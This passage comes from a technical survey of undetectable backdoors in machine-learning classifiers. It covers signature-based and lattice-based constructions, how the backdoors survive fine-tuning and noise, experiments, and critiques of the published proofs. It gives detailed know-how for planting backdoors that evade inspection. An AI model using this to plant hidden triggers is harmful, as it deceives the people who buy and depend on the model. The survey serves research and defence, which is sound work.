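4. Output the first one that passes.

This succeeds with probability at least ε, so if the scheme is unforgeable, ε is negligible. The argument also shows that the backdoor doesn't affect measured accuracy, because if valid signatures turned up in natural data at a noticeable rate, collecting data would be a way to forge them.

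The guarantee goes a little beyond black-box undetectability. The weights of h̃ contain vk but not sk, and under the security definition the forger already has vk. So even someone who has read every weight cannot find an input on which h̃ and h differ. An inspector at the bank could discover the verifier and remove it, but could not produce a wrongly approved application as evidence. Similarly, Shumow and Ferguson could show that a key to Dual EC might exist, but not that anyone held it.

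The proof of non-replicability shows that if a customer can use many purchased doctored inputs to make a new one, an outsider who has only the model can do equally well. The outsider generates a fresh pair of keys, puts the new verification key into a copy of the model, and runs the customer's method on that copy, signing whatever the method requests. If the method produces two nearby inputs that get different outputs, and neither contains a valid signature, both models give the same outputs as h on those inputs, so the pair also works on the original model. If one of the inputs contains a new valid signature, the method has forged it, which happens with negligible probability.

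For this to work, the customer must not be allowed to submit a purchased input as either member of the pair. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition rules this out for only one member, so taken literally, it would let a customer win by submitting a purchased input and its original in reverse order. Extending the rule to both members fixes this.

### What it looks like in an image

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces signatures of 512 bits. The trainer can store one bit in the lowest binary digit of each of 512 numbers, which is 0.34% of the numbers in the image. About half of those digits will already be right by chance, so a typical doctored image differs from the original in about 256 numbers, each by 1, which is too small a difference for anyone to see.

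At this size, √d is only about 388, so embedding the signature doesn't clearly change fewer coordinates than an ordinary adversarial example does. Ignoring constants, a 512-bit signature is smaller than √d only when the input has more than 262,144 coordinates.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version of this attack around ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. A decoder extracts a message and a signature from the lowest bits of fixed pixels, and a separate verifier checks them. If the signature is valid, the program swaps the scores of two classes so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images, accuracy fell from 92.29% with the signature in the wrong place to 0.80% with it in the right place. On ImageNet, which has larger images, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%.

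They also tried Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its signatures are 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits) long. They take up about 13% of the numbers in a 224 × 224 image and don't fit in a CIFAR-10 image, which contains only 3,072 numbers. Extracting and checking signatures made the backdoored system take up to 25.8 times as long as the clean one, with the worst slowdown for ResNet-18 with Dilithium2 on ImageNet. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel decoding to reduce it.

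A delay like this could reveal the backdoor. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's outputs, not its running time, and the algorithm checks every input, doctored or not, for a signature. A customer who knows roughly how fast ResNet-18 should run might notice that the model is doing extra computation.

Their design also loses the full rule's non-replicability. The attacker signs a short text plus the image's true label and stores this message in the image next to the signature. Because the message does not depend on the rest of the image, someone who gets hold of one doctored image can copy all its lowest bits onto another image of the same size, and the verifier will accept the result. Ngo and colleagues state that their backdoor is non-replicable, but this attack shows that the design as described is not. Signing the rest of the image, as in the full rule, would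 prevent this attack.

### Building the verifier out of neurons

In that experiment the verifier was ordinary code running beside the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make it part of the network itself. Their basic unit is the perceptron, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with two inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 2 computes AND. Lowering the threshold to 1 gives OR, and a single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT. These three gates are enough to build any digital circuit, including a signature verifier.

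Translating signature verification directly into a neural network would produce a deep network, since verification takes many steps in sequence. The signer can instead include a full record of the verification computation in the signature, so the network only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. It can check all the steps at once, since each check needs only a few bits, and combine the results with one large AND. The network's depth stays constant however long the computation is, but the signature takes up more of the input.

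A scheme based on lattices does better. The message m and signature σ are strings of bits, and the verification key consists of tables A₁, …, Aₙ and targets y₁, …, yₙ. A signature is valid if m·Aᵢ·σ equals yᵢ modulo q for every i. Finding bits that satisfy all these equations is believed to be hard without the signing key, even approximately. Four layers are enough to check them:

1. Multiply each bit of m by each bit of σ.
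2. For each i, add up these products with weights from Aᵢ, subtract yᵢ to get a number z, and compute sin(πz/q).
3. Check whether each result is close to zero.
4. Output 1 if all of them are.

The sine does the modular arithmetic, because it is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q. With q = 8 and a target of 1, a sum of 17 gives sin(2π) = 0 and passes, while a sum of 5 gives sin(π/2) = 1 and fails. Running this check in parallel with a network of depth d gives a network of depth max(d, 4), so a network with at least four layers gets no deeper.

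Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the resulting network looks more like a naturally trained one than a general-purpose verifier would, but they could not prove this. It might not fool a careful inspector, because few ordinary networks use sine units, and the first layer multiplies pairs of input bits in a regular pattern that training would be unlikely to produce. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor for a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Later work tries to hide the verifier by obfuscation.

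The backdoor also works in practice with other signature schemes. In the master's thesis *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, van Harskamp (2025) implemented it with RSA and with Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, whose verifier evaluates quadratic equations.

A verifier made of neurons can have weaknesses that one made of ordinary code doesn't. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues point out in *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026) that cryptography is normally designed for computers that work on bits, whereas neural networks work on real numbers. According to *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 Real World Crypto talk on the same problem, an attacker can break block ciphers (a common kind of encryption) in linear time if they are built from standard neurons in the natural way.

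That result doesn't directly break the signature backdoor, because its verifier contains no secret to steal. But the unforgeability proof assumes that every input is a string of bits. If a network accepts 0.5 where the proof assumes a 0 or a 1, an outsider might find a fractional "signature" that passes verification. Perceptrons avoid this because their thresholds turn every number into a 0 or a 1 before verification. The output of a ReLU unit, the type common in practice, is max(0, x), which changes gradually and so cannot reproduce a sharp threshold exactly.

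### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Customers who buy a model often fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little more on their own data. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Customers might hope that fine-tuning would damage a backdoor even if nobody knew it was there.

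Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can build a network that gradient descent cannot change. Given any network of perceptrons, the trainer places three identical copies side by side and adds an output unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can alter at most one of the three votes, so the majority stays the same. The output unit fires if the votes add up to at least 3/2. Since the copies always agree, the sum is either 0 or 3, and the threshold can move anywhere between those values without effect. The derivative with respect to each weight is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the network as it was. The new network computes the same function as the original, is about three times as large, and has one extra layer.

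This result applies less to real fine-tuning than it seems to. A perceptron's output jumps between 0 and 1, so even without the copies, a tiny change to one weight almost never affects it. Gradient descent couldn't have trained such a network, which is why people train networks with smoother units. The customer would also notice that fine-tuning had no effect, and anyone who opened the file would find three identical copies.

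The proof also covers only errors that depend on the weights solely through the network's output. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step regardless of the output. If it shrinks the three voting weights from 1 to below 1/2 and leaves the threshold at 3/2, the votes can't reach the threshold and the output unit stops firing. The theorem also doesn't cover a customer adding noise to many weights at once or deleting parts of the network.

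The same paper gives a simpler argument, more relevant to practice, that the backdoor can survive fine-tuning. The customer's data contain no valid signatures, so the verifier outputs 0 on every training example. If its last unit is a threshold or a ReLU that stays switched off, the gradient for every weight inside the verifier is zero. Fine-tuning can then leave the verifier intact while the customer sees the rest of the model learn normally. This doesn't require three copies, but it depends on how the trainer builds the verifier and connects it to the output, and weight decay could still damage the verifier.

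### Rounding and noise

One objection to this backdoor is that the signature is fragile. In the experiments of Ngo and colleagues, one wrong pixel stopped the backdoor from working. They resized the ImageNet pictures before adding signatures and assumed that the attacker could supply raw images. A system that resized or compressed incoming images would probably destroy the signature by accident.

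Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest deliberately disrupting the signature by replacing the last coordinates of every input with zeros or random bits. This only works if the signature is there, and the trainer can put it anywhere. Someone who can't find it could instead randomise the lowest bit of every number in an image, which would reduce accuracy only slightly on most pictures.

Goldwasser and colleagues reply that the trainer can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover the original from a damaged copy. Suppose noise flips each lowest bit with probability 10%. An unprotected 512-bit signature stays intact with probability 0.9⁵¹², or about 4 in 10²⁴. If the trainer stores each bit 15 times and the verifier takes a majority vote, the whole signature is recovered correctly about 98% of the time. This takes up 7,680 numbers,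 or 5% of those in a 224 × 224 color image, and better codes would need fewer.

They mention this change only briefly, and protecting the signature from noise isn't enough, because the signature covers w and the verifier will reject if noise alters any part of w. So the trainer has to sign something that noise rarely changes, such as a coarse version of the image. The coarser that version is, the more images share it, and a customer can copy a signature from one of those images to another. The trainer therefore has to trade resistance to noise against non-replicability.

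No error-correcting code can recover the signature if the defender completely randomises the bits that carry it. The trainer would have to move the signature to higher-order bits, where the changes are larger and easier to see. Smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input, is a more general defence of this kind, but the defender has to guess how large a change the backdoor uses.

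### Using signatures to protect a model

Earlier work on adversarial examples had used signatures for the opposite purpose, to defend a classifier. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether a classifier could be safe against attackers with limited computing power even though adversarial examples exist. They start with any classifier that is vulnerable to small changes, and modify the task so that every input x comes with a signature. The new classifier answers as before if the signature is valid, and reports tampering otherwise. An attacker who changes x would have to forge a signature for the changed version, which is computationally infeasible.

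The classifier needs a verification key, but in the standard model of learning it gets only examples. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a new pair of keys for every example and include the verification key in the input. An attacker could then replace that key with their own, so Garg and colleagues encode it with an error-correcting code. Replacing the key now requires changing a constant fraction of the encoded key's bits, which is more than the attacker is allowed. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature by trying every possible one, and so needs only the few changes that fooled the original classifier plus one for each bit of the signature.

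A second construction covers classifiers that must always give an answer, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car. The correct label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Each input contains n copies of the signature, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An efficient attacker can't forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1, and can't damage all n copies to turn a 1 into a 0. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one copy, which makes the classifier wrong on half of all inputs.

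The defense proposed by Garg and colleagues is closely related to the signature backdoor. In both, adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find without forging a signature. In the defense, a valid signature is proof that an input is genuine, whereas in the backdoored model it triggers the misbehavior. The defense is harder to apply because somebody has to sign the genuine inputs, while the backdoor needs signatures only on the attacker's inputs. A photograph of a stop sign, for example, has no signature. Garg and colleagues' second construction uses a task invented to suit the method, and they left open whether anything similar is possible for natural tasks such as image classification.

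Ngo and colleagues propose three protective uses for a verifier attached to an ordinary classifier:

- **Watermarking.** The owner prepares 100 images with deliberately wrong labels and signs each one. An auditor who has the signatures gets the expected label every time, which is evidence of who owns the model. Without them, the match was 14% on the CIFAR-10 model and 0% on the ImageNet one.
- **Authentication.** The model gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. Without one, accuracy fell from 92.26% to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 0.09% on ImageNet, about what random guessing would achieve.
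- **Tracing leaks.** Each of 100 users gets a copy of the model that matches a different set of labels on the same test images. Every copy matched its own set perfectly and no other set by more than 23% on CIFAR-10 or 2% on ImageNet, so the owner can tell whose copy leaked.

These schemes are only as strong as the black-box assumption, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning can't remove the watermark because the verifier is separate from the network, but for the same reason a thief who has the files can delete the verifier. Another flaw is that the authentication scheme has users send their secret signing key to the system with each query. It would be safer for users to sign the query themselves and send the signature instead of the key.

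If owners started adding verifiers for these purposes, inspectors would find them harder to interpret. A verifier has no obvious place in a loan classifier today, but a dishonest trainer could then claim it was a watermark.

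## The lattice backdoor in random Fourier feature networks

Anyone who opens the model file can see the signature backdoor. To pass inspection, a backdoored network must have only the parts that an honestly trained network has, and its weights must look honestly trained too. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for networks whose first layer is filled with random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer fills that layer with patterned noise instead of pure noise, as in the earlier example of a table of numbers.

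### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a faster substitute for kernel methods, which classify a new input by its similarity to the training examples, as measured by a function called the kernel. Kernel methods are slow on large data sets because they compare so many pairs of inputs. Rahimi and Recht instead pass each input through random functions that give similar values to similar inputs, then fit an ordinary linear classifier to those values.

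In the version that Goldwasser and colleagues use, an input x has d coordinates and the trainer builds a classifier with m features:

1. For each feature, draw a vector g of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and a phase b between 0 and 1.
2. Define the feature as φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results.
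3. Fit one output weight per feature to the labelled data, and classify x by the sign of the weighted sum of its features.

The result is a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. Only the last step, fitting a linear classifier, uses data, and any fitting method works.

If two inputs are a distance r apart, the product of their feature values averages ½·exp(−2π²r²) over the random draws. This average falls to 29% of its peak at r = 0.25, to less than 1% at r = 0.5, and to about 3 parts in a billion at r = 1, so inputs one unit apart have essentially unrelated features. The network can learn only if the trainer scales the data so that related inputs lie within a fraction of a unit of each other.

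### Flipping every feature at once

Suppose the trainer knows a secret vector, the backdoor key, whose inner product with every g is a half-integer such as 0.5, −1.5 or 7.5. Adding the key to x adds 2π⟨g, key⟩ to the angle inside each cosine. This is a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which negates the cosine. Every feature changes sign, so φ(x + key) = −φ(x). The weighted sum therefore changes sign too, and the decision flips, whatever the output weights are.

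A network with two coordinates and two features is enough to check this. Take the key (2, 1), the input (0.3, 0.2) and the output weights 0.6 and 0.8:

| g | b | ⟨g, key⟩ | φ(x) | φ(x + key) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.588 | 0.588 |
| (−0.4, 1.3) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.637 | −0.637 |

The weighted sum is 0.157 before activation and −0.157 after it, so "approve" becomes "deny".

Adding the key a second time completes the turn and restores the original answer. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which the inner products are close to whole numbers. Adding the key once then leaves every feature unchanged, which gives an invariance-based adversarial example.

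In the actual construction the inner products are only close to half-integers. If each one is off by at most τ, each feature lands within 2πτ of its exact negative. When the squares of the output weights add up to 1, the weighted sum lands within 2πτ√m of its exact negative, so the decision is certain to flip only if the original sum was larger than that in absolute value. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the weighted sum has absolute value at least 1/mᵃ for every valid input, for some constant a. This margin assumption allows the classifier to be wrong about an input, but rules out inputs almost exactly on the decision boundary. They add that the key-holder could use ordinary adversarial methods on inputs near the boundary, since a small change is enough to flip those. If the assumption holds for only some inputs, the key still works on those.

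### Gaussian pancakes

The trainer now needs vectors that look like Gaussian noise but have these special inner products with the key. They come from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a standard Gaussian vector with d coordinates and z is a number between 0 and 1. There are two possibilities:

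- z is uniformly random and has nothing to do with y;
- z is the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩ + e, where s is a hidden direction of length 1, γ is at least 2√d, and e is a little Gaussian noise.

The solver must determine which kind of pairs these are. Without the noise and the wrap-around, ordinary linear regression would find s immediately.

An attacker turns the second kind of pair into backdoored weights by keeping only the pairs with z close to ½ and then discarding z. For each remaining vector y, γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a half-integer, so γs can serve as the key. The vectors no longer form a round Gaussian cloud but thin parallel layers stacked along s, hence the name "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are 1/γ apart. In 1,000 dimensions, γ is about 63, so the layers are 0.016 apart in a cloud with a standard deviation of 1. Along almost any other direction, the distribution looks like an ordinary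 bell curve.

A key made this way is too long to be a small change to the input. Its length is 2√d, while a typical input with standard Gaussian coordinates has length √d. Goldwasser and colleagues fix this with a sparse version. The trainer picks a small random set of k coordinates, draws those coordinates of every g from the pancake distribution, and fills the rest with ordinary Gaussian noise. The key is zero outside the chosen set, and its length is only 2√k.

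### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.3 of *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that, under the margin assumption, the trainer can plant a backdoor that changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates of an input and moves it by a distance of 2d^(1/2c). This holds for every data distribution and every whole number c. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if certain lattice problems are hard. The theorem requires the number of coordinates and the desired quality of the kernel approximation to grow together, so that the procedure runs in polynomial time.

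For a million coordinates and c = 2, activating the backdoor changes 1,000 coordinates and moves the input a Euclidean distance of about 63. This is about 6% of the length of a typical Gaussian input of that size, which is 1,000. But each altered coordinate moves by about 2, or two standard deviations, regardless of c. The signature backdoor, by comparison, can be activated by changing only the lowest bit of each altered pixel.

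A larger c makes the change smaller but weakens the security guarantee. With c = 3, the trigger changes 100 coordinates and moves the input a distance of 20. The security then comes from a lattice problem in 100 dimensions instead of 1,000, because the proof of hardness doesn't use the padding coordinates.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* points out a small gap in the proof. The proof sets the tolerance τ to d⁻ᵇ, where b is an exponent rather than a phase, and states that any b above a + 10 is large enough for the decision to flip. The argument actually requires √m·d⁻ᵇ to be smaller than m⁻ᵃ. If m = d² and a = 10, then b = 21 satisfies the stated rule but not this condition. The trainer can always choose a larger b, so the theorem still holds.

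### From a detector to a lattice problem

Suppose somebody builds an efficient detector for this backdoor. The proof turns it into a lattice algorithm, one step at a time:

1. Given vectors that are either Gaussian noise or sparse pancakes, build a network on them and run the detector, as in the earlier table example. Its answer tells the two kinds of vector apart.
2. Given ordinary pancakes, spread their coordinates over random positions in a longer vector and fill the gaps with fresh noise. This makes sparse pancakes, which the previous step can recognise.
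3. Given CLWE pairs, keep those with z near ½. This yields either pancakes or plain noise, so the detector now solves CLWE.
4. Given any lattice, use the CLWE solver to find short vectors in it. Bruna and colleagues proved that this is possible with a quantum computer.

A lattice is the set of points that can be reached by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. In two dimensions, the nonzero lattice point closest to the origin is easy to find, but nobody has published an efficient method for finding it in hundreds of dimensions when the basis vectors are long and nearly parallel. Two versions of this problem matter here. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether the shortest nonzero lattice vector is below a given length or exceeds it by a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension. SIVP is the problem of finding a full set of independent lattice vectors, the longest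 of which is within such a factor of the shortest length possible.

The final step covers every lattice, so a detector that succeeds on randomly generated backdoors would also solve the worst cases of the lattice problem. Most cryptography lacks this property. RSA, for example, relies on randomly generated numbers being hard to factor, so a proof that some numbers are hard to factor would not show that RSA is secure.

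The last step of the original argument uses a quantum computer, so the argument holds only if lattice problems are hard for quantum computers too. In 2022 Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and a colleague gave a simpler reduction to CLWE from Learning With Errors (LWE), an older problem that uses whole numbers instead of real ones. With this reduction, the backdoor can rely on lattice problems being hard for ordinary computers.

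Bogdanov and colleagues, whose own backdoor also rests on lattice problems, wrote in 2026 that these assumptions had withstood extensive scrutiny during the effort to standardise quantum-resistant encryption, and that breaking them would have sweeping consequences across computing. They also wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic primitive and that nobody expected them to, though the latter is a forecast. A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that the assumptions hold, because researchers do not think that lattice problems with such large approximation factors are NP-hard.

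Cryptographers have spent years attacking encryption standards at specific parameter sizes, but backdoored networks have no agreed parameters. Someone could break a backdoor with a small key without threatening any encryption in use.

### Why statistical tests miss the pancakes

Some of the best-known backdoor detectors are spectral, meaning they look for a direction in which the data vary more than expected. A spectral test of the first layer would measure the variance of the g vectors along every direction and look for one where it isn't 1.

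The pancakes leave almost no trace of this kind, because slicing the bell curve into thin, evenly spaced layers moves each vector only slightly, and the moves cancel out. The variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by roughly exp(−2π²γ²), ignoring smaller factors. Even if the key has only ten nonzero coordinates, γ² is 40 and the difference is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is too small for any data set to reveal.

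Goldwasser and colleagues also point to earlier proofs that a much wider class, statistical-query algorithms, needs more than polynomial effort to solve problems closely related to CLWE. These algorithms use only averages of chosen functions over the data, each with a small error. The proofs therefore don't cover methods that exploit the exact values of individual vectors, whereas the lattice reduction covers any such method that runs in polynomial time.

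The weights still contain evidence of the backdoor. An inspector with unlimited time could try every possible key on a fine grid and check whether its inner products with all the g vectors are close to half-integers. With enough features, a wrong key would practically never pass this check. The backdoor is therefore computationally but not statistically undetectable.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

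The dishonest trainer runs the honest algorithm on the customer's own data and changes only how it draws the random vectors. The bank could choose the training data itself and demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran exactly the agreed program on it. Snoogle could still plant the backdoor and supply a valid proof, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from. Asking to see the random numbers wouldn't help, because they are the first layer, which the bank already has.

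Ordinary networks also start from random weights, but training then changes all the layers. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept, and they leave open whether a similar backdoor could survive gradient descent. In the example with a million coordinates, the first-layer weights have a typical size of 1. If each one changed at random by only about 0.004, a typical inner product with the key would shift by about a quarter, and adding the key would no longer negate that feature. Gradient descent doesn't make random changes, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of training.

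Using the backdoor is also risky for the key-holder, because anyone who has one doctored input and its original can work out the key. They can then use the backdoor themselves, and the bank can use the key to prove the tampering. An inspector who could never have found the key without those inputs can quickly check that its inner products with the network's weight vectors all fall close to half-integers. In a network with 1,200 features, the chance that an unrelated vector's inner products all fall within 0.001 of a half-integer is about 0.002 to the power 1,200.

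A bank might find the key in its own records. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* notes that repeated use adds the same offset to many unrelated inputs, which could show up in stored logs. If the bank keeps refused applications with their resubmitted versions, the same difference will recur across customers. Snoogle could vary the offset by subtracting the key or adding it three times, either of which also flips the decision, but all these offsets lie on one line.

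### Building the backdoor in Python

Van Harskamp implemented this backdoor in 2025 and reported no loss of accuracy. The September 2026 preprint *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, by a team from Old Dominion University and an NSA laboratory, examines a second implementation in more detail. The team found that the attack does not need specialised cryptographic software, since two standard Python libraries for numerical work were enough.

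They wrote two programs for sampling vectors from the pancake distribution. One draws Gaussian vectors and discards those whose inner product with the key is too far from a half-integer. With a tolerance of 0.1, it keeps about one vector in five, but that fraction falls quickly as the tolerance shrinks. For keys with 32 or more nonzero coordinates and a tight tolerance, it needs between 10 million and 100 million draws to fill a network layer of 1,200 features. The other program picks a pancake at random and then a position within it, so it doesn't discard any vectors.

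The main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key with 10 nonzero coordinates, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored network's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. At a tolerance of 0.1, the key flipped 86.9% of predictions. The team traced the failures to that loose tolerance, and tightening it to 0.001 raised the flip rate to at least 99.8%. With the exponent b set to 3, the rate was at least 99.9% in all ten combinations of input size, key size and number of features they tried.

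They then looked for signs of the backdoor by testing whether the weights followed a bell curve, whether any direction had unusual variance, and whether the outputs of clean and backdoored networks were distributed differently. They found no significant difference in any test.

The results for the weights are weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, because those tests look for effects that the pancakes don't produce. By the formula above, a variance test would miss a key of this size no matter how many features the network had. To check the power of their tests of model outputs, the team compared two clean networks and again found no difference, but that comparison can only show that the tests don't raise false alarms. To measure power, they would have needed a deliberately crude backdoor, with layers wide enough for the tests to detect.

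The team also expected detection to become easier as the key became less sparse, and was reassured to find no such trend. The proof suggests that detection should instead become harder, since the number of nonzero coordinates is the dimension of the underlying lattice problem. Their largest key had 40 nonzero coordinates, and they tried no key-recovery attacks. They acknowledge that their results don't show these sizes to be cryptographically meaningful. The results do show that the backdoor is easy to build and works reliably.

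### Outsiders who need no key

The same experiment suggests that an attacker may gain little from having the real key. A random fake key flipped 48.9% of predictions. An attacker needs only one success per input, so if the attempts are independent, trying five random fake keys is enough to flip more than 95% of inputs. The team took the 48.9% as a sign that only the real key works, because chance would flip half the predictions.

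This fits the objection mentioned earlier, that outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples in these networks than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit the objection to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

The similarity formula offers one explanation. After a random step of length 1, an input's features are almost unrelated to the original ones, so the new decision is roughly a coin toss. An outsider who can query the network therefore needs about two attempts on average to flip a decision. In the example with a million coordinates, this step is about 60 times shorter than the key. Changing a single coordinate by one unit or more should alter the features similarly, whereas the key changes 1,000 coordinates.

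Choosing a different scale doesn't help the trainer. Shrinking all the g vectors makes the network less sensitive to random steps, but the key then has to grow by the same factor to keep its inner products at half-integers. The proof of undetectability requires a long key because a long key packs the layers closely together. A key that long moves the input far beyond the distance at which its features become unrelated to the original ones.

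This also undermines the comparison between a change of 63 and an input of length 1,000. Two random Gaussian inputs of that length are about 1,400 apart, so no two applicants would have related features and the network could not learn to classify new applicants. Once the trainer rescales the data so that the network can learn, the key will often be longer than the distance between two applicants, and activating the backdoor would then change a customer's application more than replacing it with somebody else's.

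Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that planted backdoors need far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples therefore fails for this construction. The key-holder still has some advantages, because the key works on the first attempt for practically every input and without access to the model. It would be useful to a loan applicant who gets one chance and can't run the bank's classifier. The objection does not affect the proof of undetectability.

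### Whether robustness can still be certified

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors make robustness harder to certify, and their argument is sound if a suitable backdoor exists. An efficient certifier that never approves a non-robust model would approve no backdoored models. It could then approve at most a negligible share of clean models, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

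"Robust" here can only mean robust on natural inputs, because no useful classifier is robust everywhere. Along any path of small steps from an application it approves to one it refuses, its decision must change at some step.

The argument requires a clean algorithm that produces robust models, and random Fourier features don't appear to supply one. The outsider's attack works on backdoored networks, and it must work about equally well on clean ones, because otherwise running it would detect the backdoor. Clean networks are therefore not robust to changes of the key's length, so there is no robustness at that distance to certify.

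As reasons to expect robustness, Goldwasser and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial attacks, and add that the trainer may fit the output weights with a method that yields certifiably robust linear classifiers. But robustness only covers changes up to some size. A linear classifier can tolerate small changes in its features, whereas an input change the size of the key replaces nearly all of them.

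They also write that their reasoning applies to any future robust learning algorithm. This can't be true of every algorithm if the certifier sees the weights. For a plain linear classifier, which outputs the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the distance from x to the nearest input with a different output is |⟨w, x⟩| divided by the length of w. Anyone who has the weights can compute this distance, so no trainer can hide a closer adversarial example. In general, if an efficient certifier approves a training algorithm's models, that algorithm cannot have an undetectable backdoor that breaks the certified property.

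The claim is stronger for certifiers who can only query the model, because a trainer can add the signature backdoor to a robust classifier too. A certifier who reads the weights would see the signature verifier and could refuse to approve the model. Blocking that certifier too would require a white-box undetectable backdoor for a training algorithm whose models are robust to perturbations as large as those the backdoor key uses.

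## The sparse-PCA backdoor, from random ReLU layers to pre-trained image classifiers

The lattice backdoor works because the cosine function is periodic, but few networks use cosine units. Most use ReLU units or smoother versions of them. In an appendix, Goldwasser and colleagues sketch another white-box undetectable backdoor, this one for a random layer of ReLU units. The trainer again replaces pure noise with patterned noise, but in a simpler pattern, where the weights vary slightly more along one hidden direction than along the others. In 2026, two research teams tried to extend the idea to image classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

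### Sparse PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. In the sparse PCA detection problem, a solver receives t vectors with d coordinates each and has to decide between two possibilities:

- the vectors are pure standard Gaussian noise, with variance 1 in every direction;
- the vectors are Gaussian noise whose variance along one hidden direction v is 1 + θ, where v has length 1 and only k nonzero entries.

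To make a vector with the hidden direction, one takes pure noise and adds √θ·ξ·v, where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number.

Suppose there are 10,000 vectors with 10,000 coordinates, θ is 0.5, and v has 20 equal nonzero entries. A solver could try three tests:

- **Measure the variance of each coordinate.** The 20 hidden coordinates have variance 1.025. The measurement error is about 0.014, so several hundred ordinary coordinates will look at least as variable by chance.
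- **Find the direction with the most variance.** In pure noise of this size, the best direction has a measured variance of about 4 by chance alone, so a planted variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out.
- **Try every set of 20 coordinates.** This would work, but there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets.

If v had only five nonzero entries, each hidden coordinate would have variance 1.1, and the first test would find them easily. So v has to be spread over enough coordinates, and θ has to be small enough. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* assumes that no efficient test works if k is at most about √d and θ is far below k√(log d / t). This threshold for θ is about 0.6 in this example.

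### Planted clique

The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem. The problem starts with a graph of n nodes in which each pair is joined with probability ½. Either the graph is left alone, or k nodes are picked at random and all joined to each other, which makes them a clique. The task is to tell from the graph which of these happened.

In a random graph with a million nodes, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 33 nodes. Someone who could search every set of nodes would therefore easily detect a planted clique of 200. But the known polynomial-time methods work only when the planted clique has at least roughly √n nodes, which is 1,000 here. Under the planted clique conjecture, no efficient algorithm does substantially better.

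In 2013, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed how to turn the planted clique problem into sparse PCA. They write part of the graph as a table, with one set of nodes as rows and another as columns, and enter +1 for each joined pair and −1 for every other pair. In a random graph, the entries are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the rows have variance 1 in every direction. If the graph contains a planted clique, the clique's rows all have +1 in the clique's columns.

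One sparse direction gives equal weight to those k columns and zero to the rest. An ordinary row's projection onto this direction has an average square of 1, while a clique row's projection has a square of k, so the clique raises the variance along it. After some further randomisation, an efficient sparse PCA detector could detect this increase, so if planted clique is hard, sparse PCA must be hard too.

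The rows in this argument consist of +1s and −1s, so the 2013 result covered a broader class of data than Gaussian vectors. Later reductions produce the Gaussian version. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on one of these, a 2019 reduction by Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler.

### A weaker foundation than lattices

A detector for the lattice backdoor would solve the hardest cases of a lattice problem, but planted clique has no such guarantee. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, though the hard cases might almost never occur in random graphs. The conjecture that planted clique is hard rests on decades of failed attempts to find an efficient algorithm and on proofs that certain broad families of algorithms fail.

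Planted clique also has an attack that runs much faster than exponential time. Cliques that arise by chance have fewer than 2 log₂ n nodes, so a solver only has to look for a clique of about that size rather than all k nodes. This takes quasi-polynomial time, about n to the power of a multiple of log n. With a million nodes, there are about 10¹⁹² sets of 40 nodes, so a plain search is infeasible. But the running time grows far more slowly with n than that of the best published lattice attacks does with the dimension, so a trainer gains less security by enlarging the problem.

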